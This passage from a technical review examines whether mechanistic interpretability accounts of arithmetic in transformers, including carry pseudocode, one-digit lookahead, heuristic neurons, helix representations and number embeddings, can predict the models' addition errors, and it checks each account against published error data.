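A follow-up paper, *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025), puts the one-layer model's failure rate at 1% and gives 77778 + 22222 as a sum it gets wrong. The paper also reports a more exact figure of 12,621 failures per million questions for a one-layer model with three heads (95% confidence interval 1.24% to 1.28%).

The measured rate is close to the 1.35% that the pseudocode implies when it covers all six digits, although 1.35% is clearly outside the interval. The other possible cut-offs imply rates of 17.4% and 0.09%, which are much further away. If the test questions were random pairs of numbers, the measured rate is good evidence that failures begin with two columns that sum to 9.

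However, Quirke and colleagues do not state whether the test questions were random or came from the enriched generator. Extra carry chains in the test would raise the failure rate, so a model that failed only on longer chains, or only in some digits, could also have reached 1.26%. The network may also differ from the one Quirke and Barez first analysed, since its final training loss was 0.094, about ten times the 0.009 in the original paper.

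Even if the error rates matched, the pseudocode and the model could still fail on different sums, or fail on the same sums in different ways. Neither paper compares the pseudocode's wrong answers with the model's. Quirke and Barez sorted wrong answers by which digits were incorrect, but they did this for the model with its heads ablated, to find out what each step contributes.

The examples in the follow-up make such a comparison more important. The newest version lists 0901 as the wrong answer to 555 + 446 (the correct answer is 1001), but the pseudocode produces 0001. A simpler rule, in which a column passes on a carry only if its own two digits sum to 10 or more, produces 0901. If 0901 is a real output, the model handled even the first sum-to-9 column wrongly in this case, and the pseudocode is wrong about it. But 0901 may only be an illustration, and the examples aren't always reliable,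 since an earlier version gives 144 + 56 as 210.

Quirke and colleagues also write that the one-layer model could cascade a carry "across two digits, but not three or more". This agrees with the pseudocode if "digits" means the answer digits that a carry can reach, since a carry from the units correctly changes the tens and the hundreds. If "digits" means the columns that a carry passes through, the model should get 445 + 555 right, but the pseudocode gives a wrong answer for that sum.

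Anyone can run the missing test, because Quirke and colleagues released their trained models. On a million random five-digit sums, the one-layer model should give answers that are too low by exactly 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 about 4,500 times each, and make no other errors. These exact shortfalls would be much harder to match by luck than an overall error rate of about 1%.

### Loss figures that fit less well

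Some of the original model's loss figures are hard to reconcile with the pseudocode. Sum-to-9 questions should contain all the failures, but they have the lowest loss of the three categories. Quirke and Barez report a final training loss below 0.001 on them, compared with 0.021 on questions that need only base add.

A model that prefers a wrong digit gives the right one a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least 0.69 on that digit, or about 0.12 averaged over six digits. With an average loss below 0.001, the model can therefore fail on fewer than 1% of the questions in the category. But a model that followed the pseudocode would fail on about 8% of the random sums in which a carry passes through a column that sums to 9, and the proportion should be higher in data with extra carry chains.

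The losses on individual digits also differ from what the pseudocode implies. At the failure rates in the table above, each of the top three digits should have a loss of at least 0.003 on random sums. The loss was 0.003 on the thousands digit, but below 0.001 on both the ten-thousands digit and the leading digit. This suggests the model handled long chains better in its top two digits than the pseudocode does, which would favour the lowest estimate of 0.45%. The highest loss, 0.046, was on the tens digit, which the pseudocode always gets right.

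But these figures may rest on very few questions. The model trained on batches of 64, and sum-to-9 questions made up 6% of the enriched data. If the final loss comes from the last batch, it may reflect only about four such questions, possibly none with a long chain. The category may also consist mainly of easy cases, since Quirke and Barez's example, 17811 + 22222, has only one column that sums to 9. They warn that the final losses by category are "not very informative".

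### Adding a second layer

Quirke and colleagues tried to build models without this weakness. They added known edge cases to the training data and tested changes to the network's size and to the question format. Most of these changes did not help. Neither adding attention heads to a single layer nor inserting an extra step between the question and the answer reduced the loss. The smallest design that reduced the loss significantly had two layers with three heads each.

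The appendices are inconsistent about the effect of the extra carry chains. One says the enriched data lowered the loss, while another reports that more chains made training faster without lowering it. The second result, if it holds for the one-layer model, helps explain the failure. If the model failed on long chains only because they were rare in its training data, more examples should have lowered the loss. More examples would not remove a limit on how many columns the model can combine in one step.

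In the two-layer models, the heads first mark each column as a definite carry, a possible carry (a sum of 9) or no carry. The model then combines these from right to left, so that a possible carry becomes definite if the column to its right produces a carry. In 44444 + 55556, the units column is a definite carry and the other four are possible carries, so the carry runs through to the leading digit. The model does all of this before it writes the first digit of the answer.

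Quirke and colleagues reached this description after rejecting two earlier hypotheses. The first was that the new model used the one-layer subtasks more accurately, but it seemed to have too few active components to do all the necessary calculations before the first digit. They checked the final version by programming it in Python and running a million additions, all of which were correct. This confirms that the algorithm adds correctly. The evidence that the network uses it comes from ablation, activation patching and analyzing the heads' outputs.

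Both five-digit, two-layer models made no errors in a million questions. About 45 of every million random five-digit sums have a carry that starts in the units and passes through all four other columns, as in 77778 + 22222, so even a random test would have included some of the hardest cases. Most of the larger models, with up to 15 digits, also exceeded 99.999% accuracy. Random tests are weaker evidence of how those models handle full-length chains, because with 13-digit numbers, a carry from the units passes through all the other columns in fewer than one sum in a trillion. However, Quirke and colleagues built a separate validation set by hand to cover the edge cases.

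The improved two-layer algorithm is less useful for predicting errors than the one-layer pseudocode. The pseudocode gets some sums wrong, and the one-layer model should fail on those same sums. Because the two-layer algorithm is always right, it can't explain why one 14-digit model still made 199 errors per million. To predict those errors, researchers would have to find where that network departs from the algorithm.

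Quirke and colleagues trained two six-digit subtraction models with the same number of layers, heads and training steps but different random seeds. One made 2 errors per million and the other made 3,889. A forecast based only on the task would be the same for both, so predicting which one would do badly would require examining the individual networks.

One finding about the models that both add and subtract is close to a new prediction. A six-digit model begins to estimate the sign of the answer after reading only the first digit of the first number. If that digit is 8 or 9, a positive answer is more likely. Quirke and colleagues point out that this clue is sometimes wrong, which makes a very low loss harder to reach. The early estimate should be wrong for a subtraction such as 850,000 − 920,000, where the first digit is 8 but the answer is negative. However, the researchers do not name any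 subtractions that the model should get wrong for this reason. Other parts of the network seem to correct the estimate nearly every time, since most of the six-digit models of this type made fewer than ten subtraction errors per million.

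## Pretrained models and the one-digit lookahead

Quirke and Barez's one-layer network learned only addition. General-purpose language models learn to add while learning to continue ordinary text, and writing out a complete algorithm for one of them is much harder. Baeumel and colleagues instead proposed a single limit, hypothesizing that a model choosing an answer digit estimates the carry from only the next column to the right. This one-digit lookahead is shorter than that of Quirke and Barez's network, which also checks a second column when the first sums to 9.

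### From poor accuracy to a hypothesis

Baeumel and colleagues began with a failure that the hypothesis was later meant to explain. They tested several models on sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers, with 5,000 sums for each length, both without examples (zero-shot) and after one solved example (one-shot). Accuracy fell steeply as the sums got longer. In the preprint of February 2025, Mistral-7B answered 93.4% of zero-shot sums correctly with two numbers, 41.7% with four and 5.5% with six. Llama-3-8B fell from 99.2% to 59.5% and then 11.0%.

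The researchers then trained their linear probes on two-number sums, just before a model wrote the hundreds digit. In Mistral and Gemma-2-9B, which write one digit at a time, the probes for the units digit stayed below 24% accuracy in every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. The probes for the tens digit did notably better. In Llama-3-8B, which writes all three digits as one token, the probes could decode all three.

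Baeumel and colleagues took the weak units signal as evidence that Mistral and Gemma do not use the units column when they write the hundreds digit, and based their hypothesis on that interpretation. However, the probes looked for the units digit of the answer, when the model needs only the carry from that column. The first digit of 147 + 255 depends on whether 7 + 5 is at least 10, but not on the exact units digit. A model could represent the carry without representing the digit, and these probes would miss it.

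### The carry rule

The hypothesis becomes a forecast once it has a formula. As before, *s*(*i*) is the column sum in column *i*, counting from the right. When a model adds *k* three-digit numbers, the largest carry that the units can send to the tens is *c* = ⌊9*k*/10⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The estimated carry into the hundreds column is then one of two values, chosen with equal probability:

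estimated carry = ⌊*s*(*i*−1) / 10⌋ or ⌊(*s*(*i*−1) + *c*) / 10⌋

The first value is calculated with no carry into the tens, and the second with the largest possible carry. The model adds its estimate to the hundreds digits and keeps the last digit of the result.

For two numbers, *c* is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens sum to 13, so the two values are ⌊13/10⌋ and ⌊14/10⌋. Both are 1, which gives the correct hundreds digit, 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In 147 + 255, the tens sum to 9, so the values are ⌊9/10⌋ = 0 and ⌊10/10⌋ = 1. These differ, so the model writes 3 or 4 with equal probability.

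Adding more than two numbers makes column sums other than 9 ambiguous, because the carries can be larger. With four numbers, the largest carry, *c*, is 3, and nine of the 37 possible column sums are ambiguous: 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, for example, the tens sum to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3, depending on the carry from the units.

From such counts, Baeumel and colleagues calculated that the first digit should be right 97.4% of the time in sums of two numbers (treating all nineteen column sums as equally likely), 87.8% in sums of four and 71.9% in sums of seven. They describe these figures as "a very precise upper bound" on what the models achieved. In the preprint, Mistral's zero-shot results were 79.2% for four numbers and 50.7% for seven, so the bound is not very tight. They suspect that models also see few sums of eight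 or more numbers in training.

This part of the study explains the results after the fact, and any result below an upper bound is compatible with it. The bound also fails in one of the study's own results, where Gemma-2-9B got the first digit of two-number sums right 98.8% of the time zero-shot and 99.2% one-shot.

### Two-number sums sorted by carry

A more precise test used two-number sums grouped by how a carry reaches the hundreds column, with 100 sums in each group. The table shows how often the models wrote the correct hundreds digit.

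| Set | Example | Carry into the hundreds | Forecast | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 + 124 = 355 | None, no carries anywhere | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | 236 + 125 = 361 | None, the units carry stops at the tens | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| 3 | 246 + 155 = 401 | From the units, through tens that sum to 9 | 50% | 77% | 94% | 68% |
| 4 | 252 + 163 = 415 | From the tens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
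| 5 | 256 + 142 = 398 | None, although the tens sum to 9 | 50% | 71% | 80% | 75% |

The rule correctly predicted where the errors would be. Of the three models' 143 wrong hundreds digits, 135 were in sets 3 and 5, the ambiguous sets. But the models made fewer errors on those sets than the rule predicted. If a model guessed, its score on 100 sums would usually fall within about 10 points of 50%, and all six scores on these sets are well above that range.

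A bias toward one of the two guesses can't explain the difference. A model that uses only the tens column can't distinguish set 3 from set 5, because the tens digits sum to 9 in both. If it added a carry in 80% of these cases, it would be right on 80% of set 3 and 20% of set 5. However often it adds a carry, the two scores should add up to 100%, apart from sampling error. They add up to 148% for Mistral, 174% for Gemma-2-9B and 143% for Gemma-2-2B. So all three models use information from the units column, unless the sets differ in some other way that indicates whether to carry.

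The two scores give a rough estimate of how often each model takes the units into account. If a model does so correctly in some fraction of the ambiguous sums and guesses in the rest, that fraction is the total of the two scores minus 100%. This comes to 48% for Mistral, 74% for Gemma-2-9B and 43% for Gemma-2-2B. By this estimate, Gemma-2-9B looks two columns ahead far more often than not.

Baeumel and colleagues noticed part of the problem. In a footnote, they say that Gemma-2-9B did better on set 3 than expected and suggest that it tends to add the carry when unsure. They made this adjustment after seeing the result, and their own table contains a test of it. A model that looked only one column ahead and added the carry in 94% of ambiguous cases would get about 6% of set 5 right, but Gemma-2-9B got 80%. The footnote may still describe the cases in which the model guesses. Under the simple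 calculation, it would add a carry in about three quarters of them. But under the hypothesis, the model has to guess in every ambiguous case, and the evidence is against that.

Only a weaker claim holds, namely that these models take account of the next column reliably and the one after it unreliably. It predicts errors in the same places, but not how often they occur.

These results count as an extension, because the authors could not have predicted trouble with two-number sums whose tens digits add up to 9 just from knowing that long sums went badly. The extension is modest, however, because they had already collected answers, right and wrong, to 5,000 two-number sums, and someone who knew only column addition could have guessed that sets 3 and 5 would be the hardest. The forecast of a 50% rate was more distinctive, but it failed.

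Another study supports both findings with a much larger sample. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B gave 3,329 wrong answers to 319,972 sums with totals below 1,000. All but one of the wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit. The tens digits add up to 9 in roughly a tenth of such sums, so guessing the carry in those cases would produce an overall error rate of about 5%, but the actual rate was 1.04%. *AI-rithmetic* found that carry errors at columns that sum to 9 also persist in frontier models on much longer numbers.

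### The digits that follow a mistake

The rule, applied column by column, also implies a particular wrong answer. If a model misses the carry in 246 + 155 and starts with 3, it should still get the tens and units right, because the units column produces an obvious carry, and so write 301. According to another footnote by Baeumel and colleagues, the models tend to write 391, which is much closer to the true answer of 401. For 256 + 142 = 398, a model that wrongly starts with 4 should continue to 498, but the typical answer is 400.

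The paper's explanation is that after a wrong first digit, the model writes later digits that bring the total near the right value. This explanation is post hoc and rests on a qualitative look at the errors. The errors do show that the digits are not independent, since the tens digit depends on the hundreds digit already written. By the same pattern, a model that starts its answer to 147 + 255 with 3 instead of 4 would write 392, not 302.

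### A rival account of the same errors

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an account that could explain why the models do better than guessing. They studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. In their view, the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity to which every column on the right contributes:

carry potential = *s*(*i*−1)/10 + *s*(*i*−2)/100 + *s*(*i*−3)/1000 + …

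The true carry is the potential rounded down. The model's estimate of the potential includes random noise, so the model makes mistakes mostly when the potential is close to a whole number.

Wen and colleagues did not apply this to the lookahead study's sums, but the calculation is easy. The potential at the hundreds column is 1.40 for 147 + 293, which is safely above 1. It is 1.01 for 246 + 155 and 0.98 for 256 + 142, where a little noise could change the carry. With the units included, both of these values are on the correct side of 1, so the model should be right more than half the time.

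The two accounts make different predictions for sums such as 252 + 151, where the tens digits add up to exactly 10. Under one-digit lookahead the carry is certain, but a noisy estimate of the potential, which is 1.03, should sometimes miss it. If set 4 was a random sample of its kind, about 20 of its 100 sums had tens digits that add up to 10, and we would expect a few errors under the noise account. Mistral and Gemma-2-9B made none. This is slight evidence for a sharp distinction between digit sums of 9 and 10, but 20 sums are too few to be conclusive.

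### Six-digit sums on Llama-3

Llama-3-8B was a problem for the hypothesis because it got every hundreds digit right in sets 3 and 5, where its whole answer is a single token. Baeumel and colleagues therefore tested it on six-digit sums, whose answers need two tokens. If the model uses a one-digit lookahead, its first token should depend on the hundreds column but not on the tens or units.

They wrote three new sets of 100 sums and stated what to expect from each:

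- Set 6 has no carries and no columns that sum to 9, as in 111,234 + 111,514. It should be easy.
- Set 7 has a carry from the hundreds into the thousands, as in 111,721 + 111,435. It should also be easy.
- Set 8 has a carry that starts in the tens and passes through hundreds that sum to 9, as in 111,382 + 111,634. Accuracy should fall at the thousands digit.

Other hypotheses predict different results. Llama-3 would get set 8 right if it looked ahead by a whole token, and it would fail on set 7 as well if it ignored the second token completely. The paper reports that the 8B model showed the expected pattern, with a sharp drop at the thousands digit in set 8, but gives that model's results only as a plot.

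For the larger Llama-3-70B, they give the figures:

| Set | Hundred-thousands | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70% | 77% | 79% | 76% | 77% | 79% |
| 7 | 66% | 73% | 67% | 72% | 78% | 76% |
| 8 | 65% | 72% | 48% | 63% | 69% | 74% |

The lowest accuracy is where the hypothesis predicted it would be, but the other results in the table fit less well. Set 6 should have been easy, yet the model got only 70% to 79% of its digits right. The same model answered every carry-free three-digit sum correctly in *Modular Arithmetic*, where the prompt included a solved example, so the zero-shot format may have caused some of these errors. Accuracy at the thousands digit also fell from 79% in set 6 to 67% in set 7, although a drop of that size could be due to chance in samples of 100.

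If 21% of answers go wrong at the thousands digit for reasons unrelated to carries, guessing would get about 40% right in set 8, not far from the actual 48%. But the test has no set in which the hundreds digits sum to 9 and no carry arrives, as in 111,342 + 111,634 = 222,976. A comparison of this kind exposed the problem in the three-digit sums. Without it, we can't tell whether Llama-3 guesses or makes partial use of the tens column.

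### How good an extension is it?

The six-digit test is arguably the best case of extension among accounts of addition errors. Llama-3 had made no errors on the ambiguous three-digit sums, so its known behaviour gave no reason to expect errors on longer ones. The hypothesis predicted errors at a particular digit in a particular kind of longer sum, and they occurred there. Llama-3 also splits numbers into tokens differently from Mistral, so the prediction could not simply be copied from Mistral's errors.

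Two things reduce the forecast's value. First, predicting which digit would be wrong was less risky than it sounds, because Singh and Strouse had already found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often made off-by-one errors in the last digit of a token. The thousands digit is the last digit of Llama-3's first token, and in the example from set 8 it is the only digit in that token that the carry changes. The informative part of the forecast is that the model would do well on set 7 and badly on set 8. Second, the preprint contained both the expected outcome and the 8B result, so no public record shows which came first.

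The 70B result is a useful replication, but it doesn't raise the grade because the preprint made no definite forecast about larger models. It listed them as an open question and suggested that they might look further ahead.

### Changing the tens circuit

Baeumel and colleagues also looked for the parts of Gemma-2-9B that produce the limit the hypothesis describes. They started from *Modular Arithmetic*, an August 2025 paper by an overlapping team, which had identified groups of MLP neurons whose activations distinguish sums by the digits in a single column. When Gemma-2-9B writes the hundreds digit, the paper found a large group for the hundreds column, a smaller one for the tens (mainly in layers 28 to 31), and none for the units. It suggested that the tens group "may be responsible" for determining whether a carry affects the hundreds digit.

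To test this, the researchers ran 347 + 231 = 578, which has no carry, and replaced the activations of the tens group with those from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry. If the group transmits the carry, the first digit should change from 5 to 6. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8.

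The suggestion about the tens group was public before the intervention was published, so this part of the study is the closest to a dated forecast. The outcome was also not obvious, because when *Modular Arithmetic* tried the same change on Llama-3-8B, the carry mostly failed to reach the hundreds digit. The change usually turned 578 into 528, with the new tens digit but the old hundreds digit. But the forecast was tentative, and it concerned the effect of altering the model. It didn't include any sum that the unaltered model would get wrong, so it gets no separate grade as an account of errors.

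The intervention also tests only half of the hypothesis. It shows that information about the tens influences the hundreds digit, but this would be true of any model that adds correctly. The other half is that the units have no influence on the hundreds digit. The evidence for this is the missing units group, but *Modular Arithmetic* searched for these groups using only sums without carries, so it could not have detected a neuron that responds when the units sum to 10 or more.

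A better test would copy activations from a run on 246 + 155 = 401 into a run on 246 + 152 = 398, since the two problems differ only in the units digit of the second number. If the hypothesis is right, no component should pass information about that difference to the prediction of the answer's first digit. Gemma-2-9B's scores of 94% and 80% on the ambiguous sets suggest that some component does.

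### Changes between the preprint and the published paper

The February 2025 preprint and the later workshop paper have the same formula, calculated accuracies, Mistral scores on the five sets and expected outcomes for sets 6 to 8, so the rule was not adjusted to fit new results. The workshop paper replaces Gemma-7B, which had scored 81% on set 3 and 86% on set 5, with the two Gemma-2 models, and adds the 70B test and the intervention.

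The description of the rule became more cautious. The preprint's main text called it "a good predictor" of one-shot accuracy on the first digit, although it also said that the rule should give an upper bound. The later version moves the zero-shot results into the main text and calls the rule an upper bound on them. Baeumel and colleagues' abstract in the November 2025 workshop proceedings also uses "upper bound", a phrase missing from the preprint's abstract. The change made the claim easier to defend, because an upper bound still holds when a model does much worse than the rule predicts. It doesn't help with the ambiguous sets, where every Mistral and Gemma model in either version scored above 50%.

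The preprint does give the rule a public date. The later Gemma-2 results could have counted as tests of a dated forecast if there were a record that those models were run after February 2025. Even then, they would have been replications on the same kinds of sum, and the forecast would have failed on the 50% rate.

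## Accounts that explained errors afterwards or left them out

The lookahead hypothesis included a rule for where errors should occur. For most other accounts of addition in pretrained models, researchers studied correct answers first and examined errors later, if at all. Several of these accounts still imply something about errors, and a few would have supported predictions that the researchers never made.

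### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which represent each number up to some limit as a single token. A question such as "226 − 68 =" is four tokens long, and the model writes the answer in one step. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers turn them into an answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for this last step.

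Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern, which the authors call a heuristic. One neuron in Llama-3-8B is active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when the answer is a multiple of 8, or when its tens digit is 6. An active neuron raises the logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens) of certain answers. For 226 − 68, many small increases add up to give 158 the highest total, though no single neuron picks it out. An automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one pattern.

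This account implies that wrong answers should share patterns with the right one. The neurons are also imprecise. One that responds to sums with a tens digit of 6 most strongly promotes 164, 163, 464 and 363. When the right answer is 164, it also promotes 163 and 464, so either should be a more likely mistake than an unrelated number such as 291.

Nikankin and colleagues found their circuit using only correct answers, then asked why Llama-3-8B gets other questions wrong. With numbers up to 300, the model answers 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications correctly. They considered two possible explanations, that a question has too few heuristic neurons associated with it, or that it has enough but they give the right answer too little support.

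To decide between these, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 questions the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The questions it got wrong had more associated neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics could not explain the errors. The neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on those questions, and they concluded that this was the main cause of the errors.

If a model adds by combining many weak heuristics, it is natural to expect errors where few heuristics contribute. To its credit, the study made a comparison that could have contradicted this expectation, and reported that it did. The result also rules out an obvious forecasting method, because expecting failures where the heuristic count was low would have been wrong on average.

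The comparison was not a forecast, however, because the authors sorted the questions by outcome before comparing them. A slight difference between two averages also gives no cut-off for predicting whether the model will get a new question wrong. Weak support for the right answer is also close to a restatement of the error. The model outputs the token with the highest logit, and these neurons supply much of that logit, so a wrong answer usually means that the right one had less support than a competing answer. The comparison left out the competing answer's support.

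A researcher could have used the account to predict errors by treating every heuristic as an exact rule, adding up the votes for each possible answer, and listing the additions in which a wrong answer gets the most votes. There are 90,601 additions with both numbers from 0 to 300, and at 97% accuracy Llama-3-8B gets about 2,700 of them wrong, which is enough to test the list. The votes would have to be calculated from the rules, because using the neurons' measured activations would amount to running the model. The list would probably miss many errors, since the authors found that some neurons often stay inactive when their rule applies.

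Nikankin and colleagues predicted failures in a damaged model but explained the intact model's errors only afterwards. For each question, they worked out which heuristics should apply and removed some of the neurons that implement them. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to other heuristics. The experiment supports their account of how the model gets answers right but, like the change to the tens circuit in Gemma-2-9B, doesn't predict the intact model's errors.

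### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a more orderly mechanism in some of the same models. When tested on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

In this account, a model represents a number *a* with nine coordinates. One increases linearly with *a*. The other eight are cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for each of four periods, *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle. Position on the circle with period 10 depends only on the last digit, so 3, 13 and 23 share the same point. The authors call the line and circles together a generalized helix.

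Addition works by rotation, in which turning the clock hand for *a* through the angle for *b* gives the hand for *a* + *b*. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the final position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced real activations with fitted helices, the replacements preserved most of the activations' effect on the answer. They could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices, and they ran these tests only on questions the model answered correctly.

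Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J's errors in an appendix. More than half of its wrong answers were numbers, and of these, 45.7% were too low by 10 and 27.9% were too high by 10. They suggested that the model either failed to carry when it built the helix for the sum or misread the finished helix.

A missed carry from the units makes an answer 10 too low, and it can happen only when the units digits add up to at least 10. The authors found that such sums were not significantly more common among the errors of −10 than elsewhere. Their percentages imply more than 440 errors of −10. If missed carries had caused all of these errors, all would have involved a carry from the units, compared with 45% of random sums. The test could have missed a small effect of carries, but it would have detected a difference that large.

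They therefore looked at how the model reads the helix. Its logits usually rose and fell with a period of 10, so answers 10 above or below the right one also got high logits. The logits also tended to decline as the candidate answers grew, which would explain why errors of −10 were more common than errors of +10 and why the model did worse with larger numbers.

This explanation is post hoc, but the helix could have predicted the errors of 10. Suppose the model scores each candidate answer by how well its clock hands line up with those of the true sum, with equal weight for all four circles. Each circle then contributes cos(2π*d*/*T*), where *d* is the candidate's distance from the right answer:

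| Distance from the right answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.31 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

An answer that is off by 10 scores almost as high as the right answer, while one that is off by 1 scores far lower. The circles can't distinguish answers that are 100 apart, so the model must use the line or a longer period to do that. Kantamneni and Tegmark found many neurons that affect the logits with a period of about 200.

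The forecast would have been risky in Popper's sense. Someone who knew only column addition would also expect errors of 10, but mainly errors of −10 in sums with a carry from the units. GPT-J's errors did not follow that pattern, so the internal mechanism gives information about them that the structure of the task does not.

However, the helix predicts only the form of the wrong answers. The scores in the table depend on the distance from the right answer, not on the numbers being added, so they are the same for 12 + 15 and 62 + 75. The decline in the logits suggests that larger sums should fail more often, but the authors measured it after they had seen the errors. The account also doesn't cover the wrong answers that weren't numbers. It may apply least to Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate model, because the helix for the sum had a weaker effect there. That model may also use other methods.

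Kantamneni and Tegmark also used error rates to argue against a simpler mechanism, in which the model adds numbers as lengths along a line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, and the fit was nearly perfect (*R*² = 0.997). But for sums below 100, adding positions on this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Small errors in position that hardly affect the fit are enough to shift a sum to the next number.

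### A network with no errors to predict

The rotation mechanism came from earlier work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a one-layer transformer that does modular addition. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 50 + 70 = 120 becomes 7. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, describe its method as follows. The network represents the numbers on circles with five frequencies, *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and scores each candidate answer *c*:

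score(*c*) = sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

All five cosines equal 1 when *c* is the right answer, so the right answer always wins.

Palumbo and colleagues compared each step of this description with the corresponding part of the network. The final answers matched on every test question, which put the mismatch rate below 0.034% with 95% confidence. Because the described method is always right, the network must have answered all these questions correctly. The description is less exact about the intermediate steps, because the match there depended on treating two values as equal if they led to the same result. When the researchers instead rounded the values from the second step to one decimal place, the estimated mismatch rate rose to 100%.

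The network made no errors on the test questions, so the account had none to explain or predict. It could still predict near misses, by predicting the margin between the right answer's score and the runner-up's. If the five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5, and the runners-up, 16 above and 16 below it, each score 2.59. For 50 + 70, the runners-up should be 23 and 104. A researcher could check this prediction against the network's logits even if the network never gave a wrong answer.

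The formula gives the same margin, 2.41, for all 12,769 possible questions, so a researcher can't use it to find the ones the network is most likely to get wrong. That would require measuring where the network departs from the formula. If someone adds noise to the activations, the network should fail first on questions with unusually low margins.

The account could also predict errors in a damaged network. Removing frequency 52 would lower the right answer's score to 4 and raise the score of the wrong answers 16 away to 3.24, cutting the margin from 2.41 to 0.76. If the network then started making mistakes, they should mostly be off by 16. A real forecast would need the actual weights of the frequencies, but this one is specific enough that a test could clearly show it to be wrong.

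### Imprecise number embeddings

If a model represents numbers as positions on circles, some errors could begin before it adds anything, because it has the wrong position for one of the numbers. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, looked for such errors in the embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. The Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 models they studied all have a separate token for each number from 0 to 999.

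In most models, a probe built on the assumption of a wave-like pattern across the embeddings identified nearly all the numbers withheld from its training. In Llama 3 1B, it failed only on 0, 4, 977 and 999.

Someone could have used this list to predict, without seeing the model's answers, that Llama 3 1B would do unusually badly on sums containing those numbers. Kadlčík and colleagues instead started from the wrong answers and counted how many involved a number that the probe had misread. The share ranged from 1.24% for Llama 3 3B to 41.22% for OLMo 2 13B. They took this as evidence that imprecise embeddings contribute to errors.

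The shares mean little without a base rate. For example, 39% of OLMo 2 1B's addition errors contained a misread number. But if the probe had misread 22% of all numbers, 39% of random sums would also contain one.

For Llama 3 1B, the four misread numbers are known, so the base rate is easy to calculate:

| Task | Misread numbers in the range tested | Share of all questions | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
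| Addition, numbers from 1 to 499 | 4 | 0.40% | 4.61% |
| Subtraction, numbers from 1 to 999 | 4, 977, 999 | 0.60% | 0.39% |

Additions containing a 4 appeared among the errors more than eleven times as often as expected by chance, but subtractions containing a misread number appeared less often than expected. A forecast based on the four numbers would therefore have failed for subtraction. It would have succeeded for addition, but covered fewer than one in twenty of the errors.

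The strongest evidence that embeddings cause errors is that fixing them made errors less frequent. Adjusting the embeddings of the four numbers until the probe could read them lowered the error rate from 17.6% to 13.0% in additions where one of these numbers was an input or the answer, and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplications. Imprecise embeddings therefore caused some of the errors, but about three quarters of the addition errors remained.

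OLMo 2 32B's embeddings looked little like waves, yet it got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so good arithmetic doesn't require wave-like embeddings.

A follow-up paper, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), found that models from the three families have the same dominant frequencies. It also reports that strengthening the wave pattern inside a model can reduce its errors. Shared frequencies can't explain why OLMo 2 1B got 22.21% of additions wrong and Llama 3 1B only 2.58%. Predicting errors would require knowing how precisely each model represents particular numbers.

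### Carry errors as noise

Wen and colleagues attribute errors to noise in the model's estimate of the carry potential. Their account covers errors more fully than those above, and they had many errors to study, because Qwen3-4B got only 28% of its sums of three ten-digit numbers completely right.

The researchers first plotted the activations of the language model's last layer in two dimensions. The points formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model could write, and each cluster contained separate bands for carries of 0, 1 and 2. Most errors lay in the gaps between clusters. At one digit position, 657 of 705 errors were off by one. The researchers developed their noise model from these observations, after they had seen the errors.

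The model assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of the carry potential, the chance of an error is

P(error) = *Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ)

where *Q*(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The first term is the chance that noise pushes the estimate below the last whole number, which makes the carry too small. The second is the chance that noise pushes it past the next whole number, which makes the carry too large.

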